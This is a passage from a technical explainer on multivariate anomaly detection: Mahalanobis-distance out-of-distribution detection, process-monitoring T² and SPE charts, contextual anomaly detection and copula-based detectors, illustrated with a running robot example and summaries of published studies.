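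A different violation of the assumptions explains much of why the distance works well on some networks and badly on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared detectors by the share of novel images they miss when the limit lets 95% of ordinary images pass. On one set of novel images, the distance missed 31% with one network and 58% with another that was better at recognising objects. In the second network, the length of the feature vector (the square root of the sum of its squared values) varied far more than it would under a bell curve, both between classes and within them. Images with short vectors got low distances whether they were novel or not. The detector could therefore miss even a plain black picture, which tends to produce a short vector.

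Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing anything else. Across 44 networks and five sets of novel images, this reduced the average share of images missed from 42.5% to 34.9%. They also tested three networks on 17 kinds of simple artificial image. The original distance failed on 5, 10 or 14 kinds, depending on the network, and the new version failed on none. Three of the 44 networks did not benefit, and two of these already had well-behaved vector lengths.

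Janiak and colleagues found a smaller average gain from dividing by the length on their own selection of 12 networks, where the share missed fell from 37.2% to 36.0%. On two of the networks, it made detection worse by about three percentage points. They therefore divided by a power of the length instead and chose the power from training data alone, which brought the average to 35.3%. The best power varied widely between networks and was sometimes negative, which means long vectors had to be made longer.

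Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, extended the comparison to many kinds of detector and found that no family was best everywhere. The ranking depended on the type of network, how tightly its classes cluster, and how different the novel images were. By measuring the clustering, they could shortlist good detectors for a new network without any novel data. Their choices came much closer to the best available detector than any single fixed choice did. A Mahalanobis detector's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

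A Mahalanobis distance computed on a network's features can only detect changes that affect those features. The clearest failure comes from EEG, the electrical activity measured on the scalp. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, trained networks to make diagnoses from EEG and then altered test recordings in ways that could happen in a hospital. When they changed the reference electrode, which alters the relation between all the channels, the distance detected it with an AUROC between 79 and 93. When they removed high frequencies, the AUROC was between 50 and 54, close to guessing, although the networks' inputs had clearly changed.

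Removing low frequencies gave values between 15 and 35, so the altered recordings were usually closer to a class mean than the real ones. The more Bomatter and Gouk removed, the closer the recordings were to a mean. This may be because a recording with less activity produces weaker features, as plain pictures did in Müller and Hein's work. When there are many features, a state very close to the mean is unusual, even though ranking states by D² makes it look the most ordinary. With 50 normally distributed features, 98% of ordinary states have a D² between 30 and 76, and a state that is exactly average on every feature, with a D² of 0, would be extremely unusual. A lower limit on D² would catch such states but also cause some additional false alarms.

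## How does process monitoring check many correlated sensors at once?

A chemical plant may record hundreds of temperatures, pressures and flows. Many of them move together because only a few underlying events drive the process at any time (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995, *Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes*). The traditional monitoring tool is the *control chart*, which plots one quantity over time between an upper and a lower limit. A set of these charts is a per-feature range check, so it misses states in which every reading is within its limits but the combination is new.

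MacGregor and Kourti give the example of a product with two quality measurements whose correlation is −0.94. A customer complains about one lot, although both measurements are well inside their 99% limits and the customer accepts other lots that are further from target on each. Only a plot of one measurement against the other shows that the lot lies outside the ellipse formed by normal production. Even so, MacGregor and Kourti wrote that industry still used single-variable charts almost exclusively.

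Harold Hotelling published the alternative in 1947, after wartime work on testing bombsights. In *A Generalized T Test and Measure of Multivariate Dispersion* (Hotelling, 1951), he asks which combinations of range error (along the flight path) and sideways error should count as a defect. Sideways errors are usually larger, because the crew can't easily correct the aircraft's course in the last few seconds, so normal bombs fall in an ellipse around the target rather than a circle. Of all regions that hold 99% of normal bombs, the ellipse has the smallest area, so abnormal bombs that scatter widely are least likely to land in it. For the robot, the 99% ellipse has about a third of the area of the 99% circle. Hotelling notes that the argument covers a very wide class of abnormal bombs, but not every kind.

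Hotelling's T² is the squared Mahalanobis distance with a covariance matrix estimated from past data, and a T² chart plots it over time. With many correlated sensors, T² has the weakness described in the previous section because it divides by very small and poorly estimated variances. MacGregor and Kourti also object that the directions with the least variance generally contain noise, so a slight deviation there can raise an alarm while having almost no effect on the product.

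### Splitting the distance into two statistics

Process engineers therefore treat the large-variance and small-variance directions separately:

1. They collect data from periods when the plant ran well, leaving out any period with the kind of event they want to detect later.
2. They standardise each sensor to mean 0 and variance 1.
3. They find the *principal components*, which are the rotated axes of the previous section in order of decreasing variance.
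4. They keep the first A components. They often choose A by cross-validation, which tests how well the components reproduce data left out of the fit.
5. For each new reading x from p sensors, they compute

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + t_A²/λ_A

SPE = (x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₚ − x̂ₚ)².

Here tᵢ is the reading's coordinate on the i-th component, λᵢ is the training variance along that component, and x̂ is the reading reconstructed from only the kept components. T² measures unusual movement within the kept components. SPE, the *squared prediction error*, also called Q, measures the part of the reading that those components don't reproduce.

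For the robot, the first component is the scaled sum of speed and clearance. If an engineer keeps only this component, the fast-and-narrow state (+1.5, −1.5) has a T² of 0, as in the previous section. Its reconstruction is (0, 0), which leaves residuals of +1.5 on speed and −1.5 on clearance, so its SPE is 4.5, compared with an average of 0.1 in training. The fast-and-wide state has a T² of 2.4, the same as its D², and an SPE of 0 because the component reproduces it exactly.

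SPE alone would miss a state with a speed of +5 and a clearance of +5. Its SPE is 0 because it keeps the usual relation between the two, but its T² is 26. MacGregor and Kourti show the two statistics responding at different times in an industrial polymer reactor. They built a model from 23 good batches, using ten process variables at 83 time points, and applied it to a batch that had yielded a poor product. SPE was above its 95% limit almost throughout, while T² crossed its limit only after 15 time points. They described this as a feasibility study and said that such a model usually needs more than 50 good batches.

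SPE does not divide by the variances of the discarded components, so a badly estimated small variance can't inflate it. For the same reason, SPE is less sensitive than D² to a break in a very tight relation between sensors. Suppose the discarded components have variances of 0.5 and 0.001. A deviation of 0.3 along the second is more than nine standard deviations and would add 90 to D², but it adds only 0.09 to SPE, which averages about 0.5.

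### Setting the limits

The limit for T² comes from the F-distribution formula in the previous section, with the number of kept components in place of the number of features. This greatly reduces the data needed. With 100 training states and five kept components that clearly stand out from the rest, the limit is 16.9, close to the 15.1 that would apply if the covariance matrix were known. With all 50 features, the gap between the two limits was far larger.

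For SPE, Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, worked out tests for the residuals of a single reading and of a group of readings. Jackson and Mudholkar assume that the covariance matrix is known, which they consider reasonable for many quality control applications. *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) gives the usual approximate limit as

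Q = θ₁ [1 − θ₂h₀(1 − h₀)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h₀²)/θ₁]^(1/h₀),

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the sums of the discarded variances, of their squares and of their cubes, h₀ = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), and z is 2.33 for a 99% limit. The robot has one discarded variance, 0.1, so h₀ is 1/3 and the limit is 0.66. The fast-and-narrow state exceeds it almost sevenfold.

These formulas assume normally distributed data. *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) instead sets the limits from the observed values of the two statistics and corrects for running two charts at once. Keeping the overall false alarm rate at 1% limits each chart's rate to about 0.5%.

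A small but lasting change may never cross either limit. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) lists this as a known weakness of T² charts. The standard remedies, multivariate CUSUM and EWMA charts, accumulate deviations over successive readings, so a small but lasting change eventually raises an alarm.

### Results on the Tennessee Eastman process

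The usual benchmark is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. A detector receives 52 or 53 variables, including measurements and valve positions, every three minutes. In the standard test runs of 960 samples, the fault starts after sample 160.

*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors trained only on fault-free data. The simplest raises an alarm when any sensor is more than three standard deviations from its mean. Another applies principal component analysis (PCA) at several time scales and, like SPE, uses the reconstruction error to raise alarms. Two are neural networks: an autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs the readings, and an LSTM, which is designed for sequences. The last, a regression ensemble,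 predicts each sensor from all the others with a linear formula. The table gives their accuracy in per cent on eight of the 17 faults.

| Fault | Type | Sensor limits | PCA error | Autoencoder | Regression ensemble | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6: loss of feed A | Step | 87 | 86 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| 5: condenser cooling water temperature | Step | 41 | 16 | 66 | 100 | 29 |
| 12: condenser cooling water temperature | Random variation | 86 | 83 | 84 | 98 | 98 |
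| 11: reactor cooling water temperature | Random variation | 72 | 48 | 52 | 70 | 72 |
| 10: temperature of feed C | Random variation | 49 | 19 | 19 | 66 | 21 |
| 13: reaction kinetics | Slow drift | 83 | 79 | 80 | 93 | 95 |
| 14: reactor cooling water valve | Sticking valve | 87 | 79 | 86 | 100 | 99 |
| 19: undisclosed | Unknown | 42 | 9 | 10 | 69 | 23 |

Surprisingly, the separate sensor limits scored higher than the PCA error on all 17 faults. This may be partly because 53 separate limits give many more chances for an alarm. If the sensors were independent, about 13% of ordinary samples would exceed at least one limit. Many of the faults also involve marginal novelty, meaning that they push at least one variable out of its range. For example, when the reactor's cooling water is too warm, the control system changes the water flow, and the flow reading becomes unusual.

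The scores are more useful for comparing faults than for ranking methods. In a standard run, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 160 of the 960 samples correctly, or 17%. The PCA error scored 9% on fault 19, so either it raised many false alarms or the figures are not plain accuracy. Ammar Khodja and colleagues don't give false alarm rates for the individual faults.

The neural networks had no consistent advantage. The autoencoder was within about four points of the PCA error on 15 of the 17 faults, and the entirely linear regression ensemble beat the LSTM on 11 and tied on one. The ensemble tests dependence directly. For the robot, regression predicts a speed of −1.35 from a clearance of −1.5. The fast-and-narrow state's speed of +1.5 is 2.85 higher, which is 6.5 times the typical prediction error.

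The comparison leaves out three faults: a step in the temperature of feed D, random variation in the same temperature, and a sticking condenser valve. According to a second paper from the group, *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026), researchers widely regard them as undetectable. The paper's graph neural network, which learns links between sensors, had an AUROC of 50 to 54 on these three, close to guessing. It reached 89 to 93 on the other random-variation faults but only 52 to 70 on most of the other step faults. This difference is probably due to the preprocessing, which subtracts each sensor's average over a short window and so removes most of a lasting shift.

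Other recent work keeps the two statistics but replaces the linear model. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) computes T² and SPE from a neural network and reports better detection than competing methods, particularly on difficult faults, including two of the three supposedly undetectable ones. *High-Dimensional Statistical Process Control via Manifold Fitting and Learning* (2025) ran ten copies of the simulator together and put each fault in only one of them. PCA monitoring detected none of the faults, but methods that fit a curved surface to the data, without a neural network, did detect some. The paper's explanation is that feedback control makes the relations between sensors nonlinear, so a flat set of components fits them poorly. The test was deliberately hard, because nine tenths of the readings stayed normal.

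### Tracing an alarm to a sensor

An alarm on T² or SPE does not identify the sensor at fault. A *contribution plot* divides the statistic among the sensors and shows each one's share as a bar. For SPE, the simplest share is the sensor's squared residual, (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

MacGregor and Kourti demonstrate the method on a simulated polyethylene reactor, using a relative of PCA that also takes product quality into account. As deposits built up in the reactor's second zone, both charts quickly raised an alarm. The two variables that contributed most were the temperature of the mixture leaving that zone and the temperature of the coolant entering its jacket. Together these point to poor heat transfer, which would lead an operator to suspect deposits.

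The plot can also point to the wrong sensor, because the reconstruction of each reading uses all the others. Suppose the robot measures clearance separately on its left and right, the two are independent, and speed follows their sum exactly. With two components kept, SPE measures only violations of that relation. If the left sensor reads 2 too low while everything else is average, SPE is 1, of which speed contributes 0.5 and each clearance sensor 0.25. The largest bar belongs to speed, which is normal, and the bars for the working right sensor and the faulty left one are equal.

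*Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring* (Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde, 2000) first reported this effect, called *smearing*. *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues, 2013) found it in all three common ways of calculating contributions. One alternative multiplies each residual by the sensor's deviation from its mean. In the robot example, this would correctly attribute the whole SPE to the left sensor, but only because the other readings are exactly average.

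Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated six sensors driven by three underlying variables and added errors to one or two sensors at a time. For small errors in a single sensor, the better contribution methods identified the faulty sensor more often than choosing the sensor furthest from its mean. With two faulty sensors, choosing those furthest from their means worked better. Squared residuals identified the right pair at most 7% of the time, compared with 6.7% for picking two of the six sensors at random.

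Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore recommend using all sensors jointly to detect a fault, then checking each sensor's own deviation to find the source, unless the principal components have a clear physical meaning. That advice suits broken sensors, which they tested in simulation. In the fast-and-narrow state, both sensors work and deviate by an ordinary 1.5 standard deviations, so an operator needs to see the two readings together, along with the normal speed for that clearance.

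## When is a value new only in its context?

A clearance of −1.5 is ordinary when the robot drives slowly and very unusual when it drives fast. Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in the survey *Anomaly detection*, call this a *contextual* or *conditional* anomaly, one that is anomalous in a specific context but not otherwise. They divide the features into contextual ones, which determine the context, and behavioural ones, which the detector checks within that context. In a time series, the time of a reading is a contextual feature and its value is a behavioural one.

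Song, Wu and colleagues (2007), in *Conditional Anomaly Detection*, developed an early general method for finding values that are anomalous only in context. They were concerned that analysts who receive too many unremarkable alarms soon stop using the software. One remedy is to let users decide, from their knowledge of the field, which features can count as anomalous by themselves and which only affect what is normal for the others.

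Somebody therefore has to choose which features to treat as context, and the right choice depends on what the detector is for. The building determines the robot's clearance and the robot controls its speed, so an engineer who wants to catch reckless driving would treat clearance as context. An engineer who wants to check the clearance sensor would treat speed as context, as in the calculation below.

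### Splitting the distance into two parts

The regression in the previous section predicted the robot's speed from its clearance. If we instead predict clearance from speed, the expected clearance at a speed of 1.5 is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or 0.44. The fast-and-narrow state is again 6.5 standard deviations from the prediction.

The Mahalanobis distance already contains this calculation. For one behavioural feature y,

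D² = D²(context) + ((y − ŷ)/s)²,

where D²(context) uses only the context features, ŷ is the linear prediction of y from them, and s is the standard deviation of the prediction error. In the fast-and-narrow state, speed alone contributes 1.5² = 2.25 and clearance given speed contributes 42.75, which add up to the familiar 45. Nearly all the novelty is in the combination.

A joint detector sets a limit on the sum, and a conditional detector sets one on the second part alone. Each limit in the table gives false alarms on 1% of ordinary states.

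| Speed, clearance | From speed | From clearance given speed | D² | Joint detector (limit 9.2) | Conditional detector (limit 6.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.12 | 2.4 | Pass | Pass |
| 1.5, −1.5 | 2.25 | 42.75 | 45 | Alarm | Alarm |
| 4, 3.6 | 16 | 0 | 16 | Alarm | Pass |
| 0, 1.2 | 0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | Pass | Alarm |

In the third state, the robot drives faster than it ever did in training, but its clearance is exactly as expected for that speed. A range check with bounds at ±3.2 would also raise an alarm, so only the conditional detector lets the state pass.

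The last state passes the joint detector because the joint limit has to allow for ordinary variation in both features. With more context features, the joint detector is more likely to miss such a state. Suppose there are 49 context features, all with ordinary values, and one behavioural feature is 4 standard deviations from its prediction. The conditional detector raises an alarm because 4² = 16 exceeds its limit. But the context adds about 49 to D², and the total exceeds the joint limit of 76 only about 13% of the time.

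### When a rare context matters

*Wisdom of the Contexts* (2021) gives the usual rule of ignoring an object when only its context is unusual. This is right when a rare context is of no interest. In *Dealing with Uncertainty in Contextual Anomaly Detection*, Bindini, Perini and colleagues (2025) give the example of doctors who want to know whether a patient's aorta is too wide. The normal width depends on age, sex, height and weight, but the doctors don't want an alarm merely because the patient is overweight.

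Bindini and colleagues also used the World Health Organization's growth curves to simulate girls' heights, with many more young girls than older ones in the training data. A joint detector missed girls who were too tall or too short for their age, and flagged others only because their age was uncommon. Li and van Leeuwen (2023), in *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection*, give a similar example with height and weight. Methods that measure distance flag an object far from all the others, while methods that model the relationship between height and weight classify it as normal.

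Ignoring a rare context is dangerous when the conditional model has no data there. The robot exceeds a speed of 4 about once in 30,000 moments, so a training set of 1,000 states almost certainly contains no example. The prediction of 3.6 comes from extending a straight line beyond the data. The standard regression formula gives it an uncertainty of only about 0.06, but the formula assumes that the line continues. Even if it does, the state may be unsafe, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and a clearance on the line may be too short to stop in. The same problem arises when an agent takes an action it never tried in its current state, where the state is the context and the action is the behaviour.

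*Robust Contextual Outlier Detection* (Liang and Parthasarathy, 2016) addresses sparse contexts with the ROCOD detector. ROCOD compares an object with others in similar contexts when there are enough of them, and otherwise relies more on a regression fitted to all the data. It therefore always gives an answer, but the answer depends most on extrapolation where data are scarcest.

Another option is to let the detector answer "unknown". Butler, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Prediction with Gaussian Process Knowledge Scores*, use Gaussian process regression, which predicts a curve whose uncertainty usually grows away from the training data. Their knowledge score is

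G = (variance before seeing the data − variance after) / variance before.

The score G is near 1 when the training data have greatly narrowed the prediction and near 0 when they have barely narrowed it. If G is below a chosen limit, the detector returns "unknown". Otherwise it checks whether the behaviour is within, for example, three standard deviations of the prediction. Butler and colleagues trained the detector on 50 points with contexts between 0 and 1 and tested it on 1,000 points, some with contexts above 1. When they removed the points with low scores, accuracy on the rest improved considerably. They leave open how to choose the limit.

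Bindini and colleagues use two Gaussian processes, one for the expected behaviour and one for its spread, so that each anomaly score comes with an interval. On data about the strength of concrete, their detector had an AUROC of 89. Skipping the 5% of cases with the widest intervals raised the AUROC on the remaining cases to 92, while skipping the 5% with the most unusual contexts lowered it to 86. However, the interval also widens the further the behaviour is from the prediction, so skipping the widest intervals may exclude some of the clearest anomalies. A robot would need to treat a skipped case as a reason for caution, because otherwise it would continue.

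### Song and colleagues' mixture model

A single straight line can't describe a robot with several driving modes. Song and colleagues therefore describe the context features by one set of bell-shaped clusters, U₁, U₂ and so on, and the behavioural features by another set, V₁, V₂ and so on. A *mapping function* gives the probability that an object from a certain context cluster has behaviour from a certain behaviour cluster. The density of behaviour y in context x is then

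p(y | x) = Σᵢ p(Uᵢ | x) Σⱼ p(Vⱼ | Uᵢ) p(y | Vⱼ),

and a low density indicates an anomaly.

Suppose the robot's speeds fall into slow and fast clusters, and its clearances into narrow and wide ones. If fast speeds occur with wide clearances 99% of the time, and slow speeds with narrow clearances 99% of the time, a clearance of −1.5 has about a hundredth of the density at high speed that it has at low speed. This model is coarse because it predicts the same average clearance for every speed that clearly belongs to the fast cluster.

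This can also cause false alarms in rare contexts. At a speed of 4, the model would still predict the fast cluster's usual clearance and treat 3.6 as too wide. Bindini and colleagues say more generally that the method may overrate the novelty of objects with unusual contexts, the problem that conditional detection should avoid.

Song and colleagues tested their method by planting anomalies in data. According to Bindini and colleagues, some of the planted anomalies were still normal for their context, so a detector could score lower for correctly accepting them. Later researchers plant anomalies by shifting the behaviour and leaving the context unchanged.

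### Predicting every feature from the others

If nobody can say which features are context, a detector can let each feature take a turn as the behaviour, as the regression ensemble did with the chemical plant's sensors. Noto, Brodley and Slonim (2011), in *FRaC*, also train one model per feature, and measure the *surprise* of each actual value in a new state, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the prediction. The score is

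Σᵢ [−log p(xᵢ | all other features) − Hᵢ],

where Hᵢ is the entropy of feature i. Subtracting it prevents features that are always hard to predict from dominating the score. In their experiments, Noto and colleagues found that FRaC detected anomalies better than an earlier feature-prediction method and two well-known detectors that don't predict features, the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine.

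For bell-shaped data, surprise grows with the squared prediction error. In the fast-and-narrow state, speed and clearance are each 6.5 standard deviations from their predictions, so the squared errors sum to 85.5, compared with an average of 2 for ordinary states. D² is lower, at 45, because it includes the broken relation once rather than twice.

Unlike D², this sum can miss marginal novelty in features that move together. With speed and clearance both at +5, each is only 1.1 standard deviations from the value that the other predicts, so the score is unremarkable. A range check would catch this state. An extreme value in a feature unrelated to all the others still raises the score, because the best prediction for that feature is its own average.

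The *chain rule* of probability avoids the double counting by predicting the first feature on its own, the second from the first, the third from the first two, and so on. The split of 45 into 2.25 and 42.75 is an example. Vine copulas also build a joint distribution from conditional pieces. *MCODE* (2015) describes a detector that applies the rule to several responses in the same context. The detector keeps the conditional probabilities as a list and looks for unusual lists, so many ordinary responses don't hide a single surprising one.

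Predicting each behavioural feature from the context alone is weaker than modelling the features jointly. In *Flow-CAD*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test with three behavioural features in which the context depends on whether the number of negative values is odd or even. Each feature, and each pair of features, has the same distribution in both contexts. They showed each detector the same behaviour in its correct context and in the wrong one, and counted how often the wrong one got the higher anomaly score. Their joint model was right every time. A network that predicted average behaviour from context was right 46% of the time, and separate models for the three features were right 50% of the time. A detector like FRaC could in principle solve this task, because the context and the signs of two features determine the sign of the third.

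### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Flow-CAD, the joint model in that test, is a neural network trained to turn random noise into behaviour that fits a given context. To score a state, it takes 16 straight paths from random noise to the observed behaviour. At 16 points on each path, it compares the movement it predicts with the movement that would lead to that behaviour. Large errors mean the behaviour doesn't fit the context.

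Li and colleagues tested 14 detectors on 20 tables of real data. They planted anomalies by shifting every behavioural feature in some rows by 10% to 50% of its range. The figures below are areas under the precision–recall curve, as percentages. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores roughly the percentage of anomalies in the table, at most 10 here. QCAD, Li and van Leeuwen's detector, estimates the spread of behaviour in similar contexts. The mixture is a simplified version of Song and colleagues' model, with five clusters. HBOS uses a separate histogram for each feature and ignores context.

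| Data | Behavioural features | Flow-CAD | QCAD | Mixture | HBOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish toxicity | 1 | 61 | 44 | 46 | 10 |
| Parkinson's disease | 2 | 98 | 92 | 75 | 2 |
| Abalone | 5 | 100 | 96 | 98 | 20 |
| Heart failure | 6 | 97 | 91 | 77 | 98 |
| Forest fires | 9 | 97 | 99 | 88 | 100 |
| Hepatitis | 10 | 99 | 98 | 84 | 99 |

Across all 20 tables, Flow-CAD had the best average rank, 1.9, followed by QCAD at 2.3 and the mixture at 4.1. The separate histograms did best on four tables, all with at least six behavioural features. Shifting that many features at once often gives some of them rare or out-of-range values, so these tables test marginal novelty as well as context.

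LoPAD, which predicts each feature from a few related ones, had the worst average rank, 11.9. Its AUROC on the heart failure data was 11, so it usually scored planted anomalies as more ordinary than real rows. A result this far below chance may reflect how the test used LoPAD more than a weakness in predicting features.

Bindini and colleagues planted anomalies in a similar way, but each of their five tables had only one behavioural feature. QCAD scored 28 on the abalone data, compared with 96 in Li and colleagues' test, probably largely because only one feature was shifted instead of five. A linear regression with a single error spread for all contexts, as in the robot example, scored 57 on the same data and also beat QCAD on two other tables. Bindini and colleagues' own detector came first on four tables, tying with the regression on one. Letting the spread vary with context helped most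 on the yacht resistance data, raising the score from 57 to 88.

Their medical test is less convincing. They trained on 1,110 healthy people and tested on patients with a heart valve defect, counting an aorta as dilated if it was at least 40 mm wide, whatever the patient's age or size. Their detector beat QCAD and ROCOD at finding these cases, but a simple limit on the width would have found them all.

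King, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data*, tried to automate the choice of context. They briefly train a network with each feature in turn as the context, and keep the one that gives new, mostly normal data the highest joint probability. They also allow for using no context. On eight datasets, the average AUROC was 79.7, compared with 76.0 for the same type of network without context. Nearly three quarters of the total gain came from one solar flare dataset with only 43 anomalies, and the chosen context made detection worse on two datasets. The procedure selects a context because it helps to predict the other features. It can't determine whether rare values of that context are harmless, so the designer still has to decide whether to ignore them.

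## Can copulas separate dependence from the single-feature distributions?

The Mahalanobis distance adds up the novelty of unusual values and unusual combinations, and it suits data that form a single bell-shaped cloud. A *copula* is a function that describes only the dependence between features, whatever the shape of their marginal distributions. An engineer can therefore model each feature and the dependence separately, then multiply the results to get the joint distribution.

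### Sklar's theorem

The first step is to replace every value with its percentile in the training distribution. The robot's speed of +1.5 becomes 0.93, because 93% of training moments are slower, and a clearance of −1.5 becomes 0.07. The cumulative distribution function Fᵢ turns a value of feature i into its percentile. Every feature is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the only remaining structure is in how the percentiles occur together. The copula C is the joint distribution of these percentiles.

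Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution can be put together from its marginal distributions and a copula:

F(x₁, …, x_d) = C(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)),

where the left side is the probability that every feature is at or below the given value. Nagler (2024), in *Simplified vine copula models*, also gives the version for densities, which is more useful for detection:

f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(F₁(x₁), …, F_d(x_d)).

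The *copula density* c is the factor by which a combination is more or less common than it would be if the features were independent, so it equals 1 everywhere for independent features. A copula fully separates dependence from the single-feature distributions only when the features are continuous, because with yes/no features more than one copula fits the same joint distribution.

For two normally distributed features with correlation ρ and standardised values z₁ and z₂,

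c = 1/√(1 − ρ²) × exp(−[ρ²(z₁² + z₂²) − 2ρz₁z₂] / [2(1 − ρ²)]).

With the robot's correlation of 0.9, c is 6.7 in the fast-and-wide state and 3.7 × 10⁻⁹ in the fast-and-narrow state. The marginal densities are the same in both states, 0.13 for each feature, so the whole difference comes from the copula. Taking logarithms shows how this relates to D²:

−log c = ½(D² − z₁² − z₂²) + ½ log(1 − ρ²).

Apart from a constant, the copula score is half the difference between D² and the sum of the squared single-feature values. In the fast-and-narrow state, D² is 45 and this difference is 40.5.

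Like FRaC's score, this one can't replace a range check. When speed and clearance are both +5, c is about 320,000, because two extreme values that agree are strong evidence of the usual relation.

The copula depends on the choice of formula, but it stays the same if an engineer records the logarithm of speed instead of speed, because the percentiles don't change. The table compares the normal copula with three other common families, all set to the same strength of dependence as measured by Kendall's tau. This is the chance that the faster of two random moments also has the wider passage, minus the chance that it has the narrower one. For the robot, tau is 0.71.

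| Copula | Density, fast-and-wide | Density, fast-and-narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.7 | 0.0000000037 |
| Clayton | 3.6 | 0.000013 |
| Frank | 5.0 | 0.00036 |
| Student-t, 4 degrees of freedom | 8.5 | 0.0095 |

All four rank the two states correctly, but their densities in the empty corner differ by a factor of more than two million. Almost no training states fall there, so the density comes from the formula rather than from observations. An engineer should therefore set the alarm threshold from the scores of ordinary states held back from training, not from the formula's probability.

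Copulas are also useful for testing detectors. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) defines *dependency outliers* as samples from a model that is fitted to real data and then has its copula set to independence. The robot that ignores the width of the passage is an example. About two thirds of its states fall inside the cautious robot's ellipse, so no detector could be expected to flag those states.

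### Vine copulas

With more than two features, standard copulas are often too rigid. Some force every pair of features to have the same dependence. A *vine copula* builds the joint distribution from two-feature copulas, each of which can come from a different family.

Let the robot have a third feature, the weight of its load. It tends to carry heavy loads through wide passages, with a correlation of 0.6. Among moments with the same clearance, it drives more slowly the heavier the load, with a correlation of −0.9. With speed, clearance and load numbered 1, 2 and 3, an engineer builds the vine as follows:

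1. Fit one copula to speed and clearance, and another to clearance and load.
2. Use the first copula to find each speed's percentile among moments with the same clearance, and the second to do the same for each load.
3. Fit a third copula to these two conditional percentiles. It describes how speed and load are related once clearance is accounted for.

The joint density is then

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(x₁) f₂(x₂) f₃(x₃) × c₁₂ × c₂₃ × c₁₃|₂.

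*Using model distances to investigate the simplifying assumption* (2016) explains that if all three copulas are normal, the third one's parameter is the *partial correlation* of speed and load given clearance. Here it is −0.9.

In a state with average clearance, a speed of +0.65 and a load of +1.2, every value and every pair of values is familiar, but the combination of all three is new. The first two copula densities, 0.93 and 0.83, are unremarkable. The third is 4 × 10⁻⁹, because the speed and the load are both at about the 93rd percentile for a passage of that width, although a load that heavy should have slowed the robot down. Comparing speed with load directly would not reveal the problem, because their overall correlation is only 0.23 and the density of that pair is 1.2.

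For d features, the vine starts with d − 1 ordinary pairs, then adds d − 2 pairs conditioned on one other feature, and so on up to a single pair conditioned on all the others. The total is d(d − 1)/2, or 10 for 5 features and 4,950 for 100. A correlation matrix has the same number of correlations, but a vine also needs a copula family for each pair. In a *D-vine*, the features are arranged in a line, and each pair is conditioned on the features between its two members.

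Nearly all practical vines rely on the *simplifying assumption* that the copula of a conditional pair is the same for all values of the conditioning features. For the robot, this assumption requires the trade-off between speed and load to be equally strict in narrow and wide passages. Suppose the correlation is −0.9 in wide passages and +0.9 in narrow ones. A single normal copula fitted to both would have a correlation near 0 and a density near 1 everywhere, so the detector would miss violations of either pattern.

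Nagler reviews how often the assumption fails in real data. In one study, the dependence between twins' birth weights changed with the length of the pregnancy. In another, the dependence between male and female life expectancy changed with a country's wealth. Tests on three sets of financial data found no violation. Researchers used many of these datasets to demonstrate tests for violations, so the results don't establish how common violations are. The order of the features also matters, because data that satisfy the assumption in one order usually violate it in another. The standard procedure puts the strongest dependence in the first pairs, so there is less dependence left to model incorrectly in the later ones.

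The assumption greatly reduces the amount of data needed. If a density is only known to be twice differentiable, the error of a general estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4)), where n is the number of training states and d is the number of features. With 20 features, halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. For a simplified vine, Nagler and Czado constructed an estimate whose error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3) for any number of features, so halving it takes eight times as much data. That error is measured from the best description their procedure can reach, which may differ from the true density. But in their simulations, the simplified vine was often closer to the true density than a general estimate was, even when the assumption was badly wrong.

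Nagler considers simplified vines valuable but thinks they need checking where the stakes are high. In his simulations, the largest error in any cumulative probability was about 0.03 for a moderate violation of the simplifying assumption and 0.06 for a strong one. He points out that an error of 0.03 can be catastrophic if the event is rare and its consequences are serious.

### A detector that traces alarms to relations

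Pearson, Zanello and colleagues (2026) built a detector on these pairs in *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas*. They chose from six copula families for each pair. Five features form ten pairs, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, possible assignments. The usual procedure selects the best family for one pair at a time, without revising earlier choices. An early mistake affects every later pair, because the conditional percentiles come from the earlier copulas.

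Their method postpones some of these decisions. It first puts strongly dependent features next to each other in the line. For each pair, it fits every family by gradient ascent, adjusting the parameters in small steps that increase the likelihood of the training data. If a statistical test can't separate the best family from its rivals, the method keeps up to four candidates. After each level of the vine, it keeps the eight best partial models, a strategy called *beam search*. Finally, it adjusts all the parameters of each surviving model together and selects the model with the highest likelihood.

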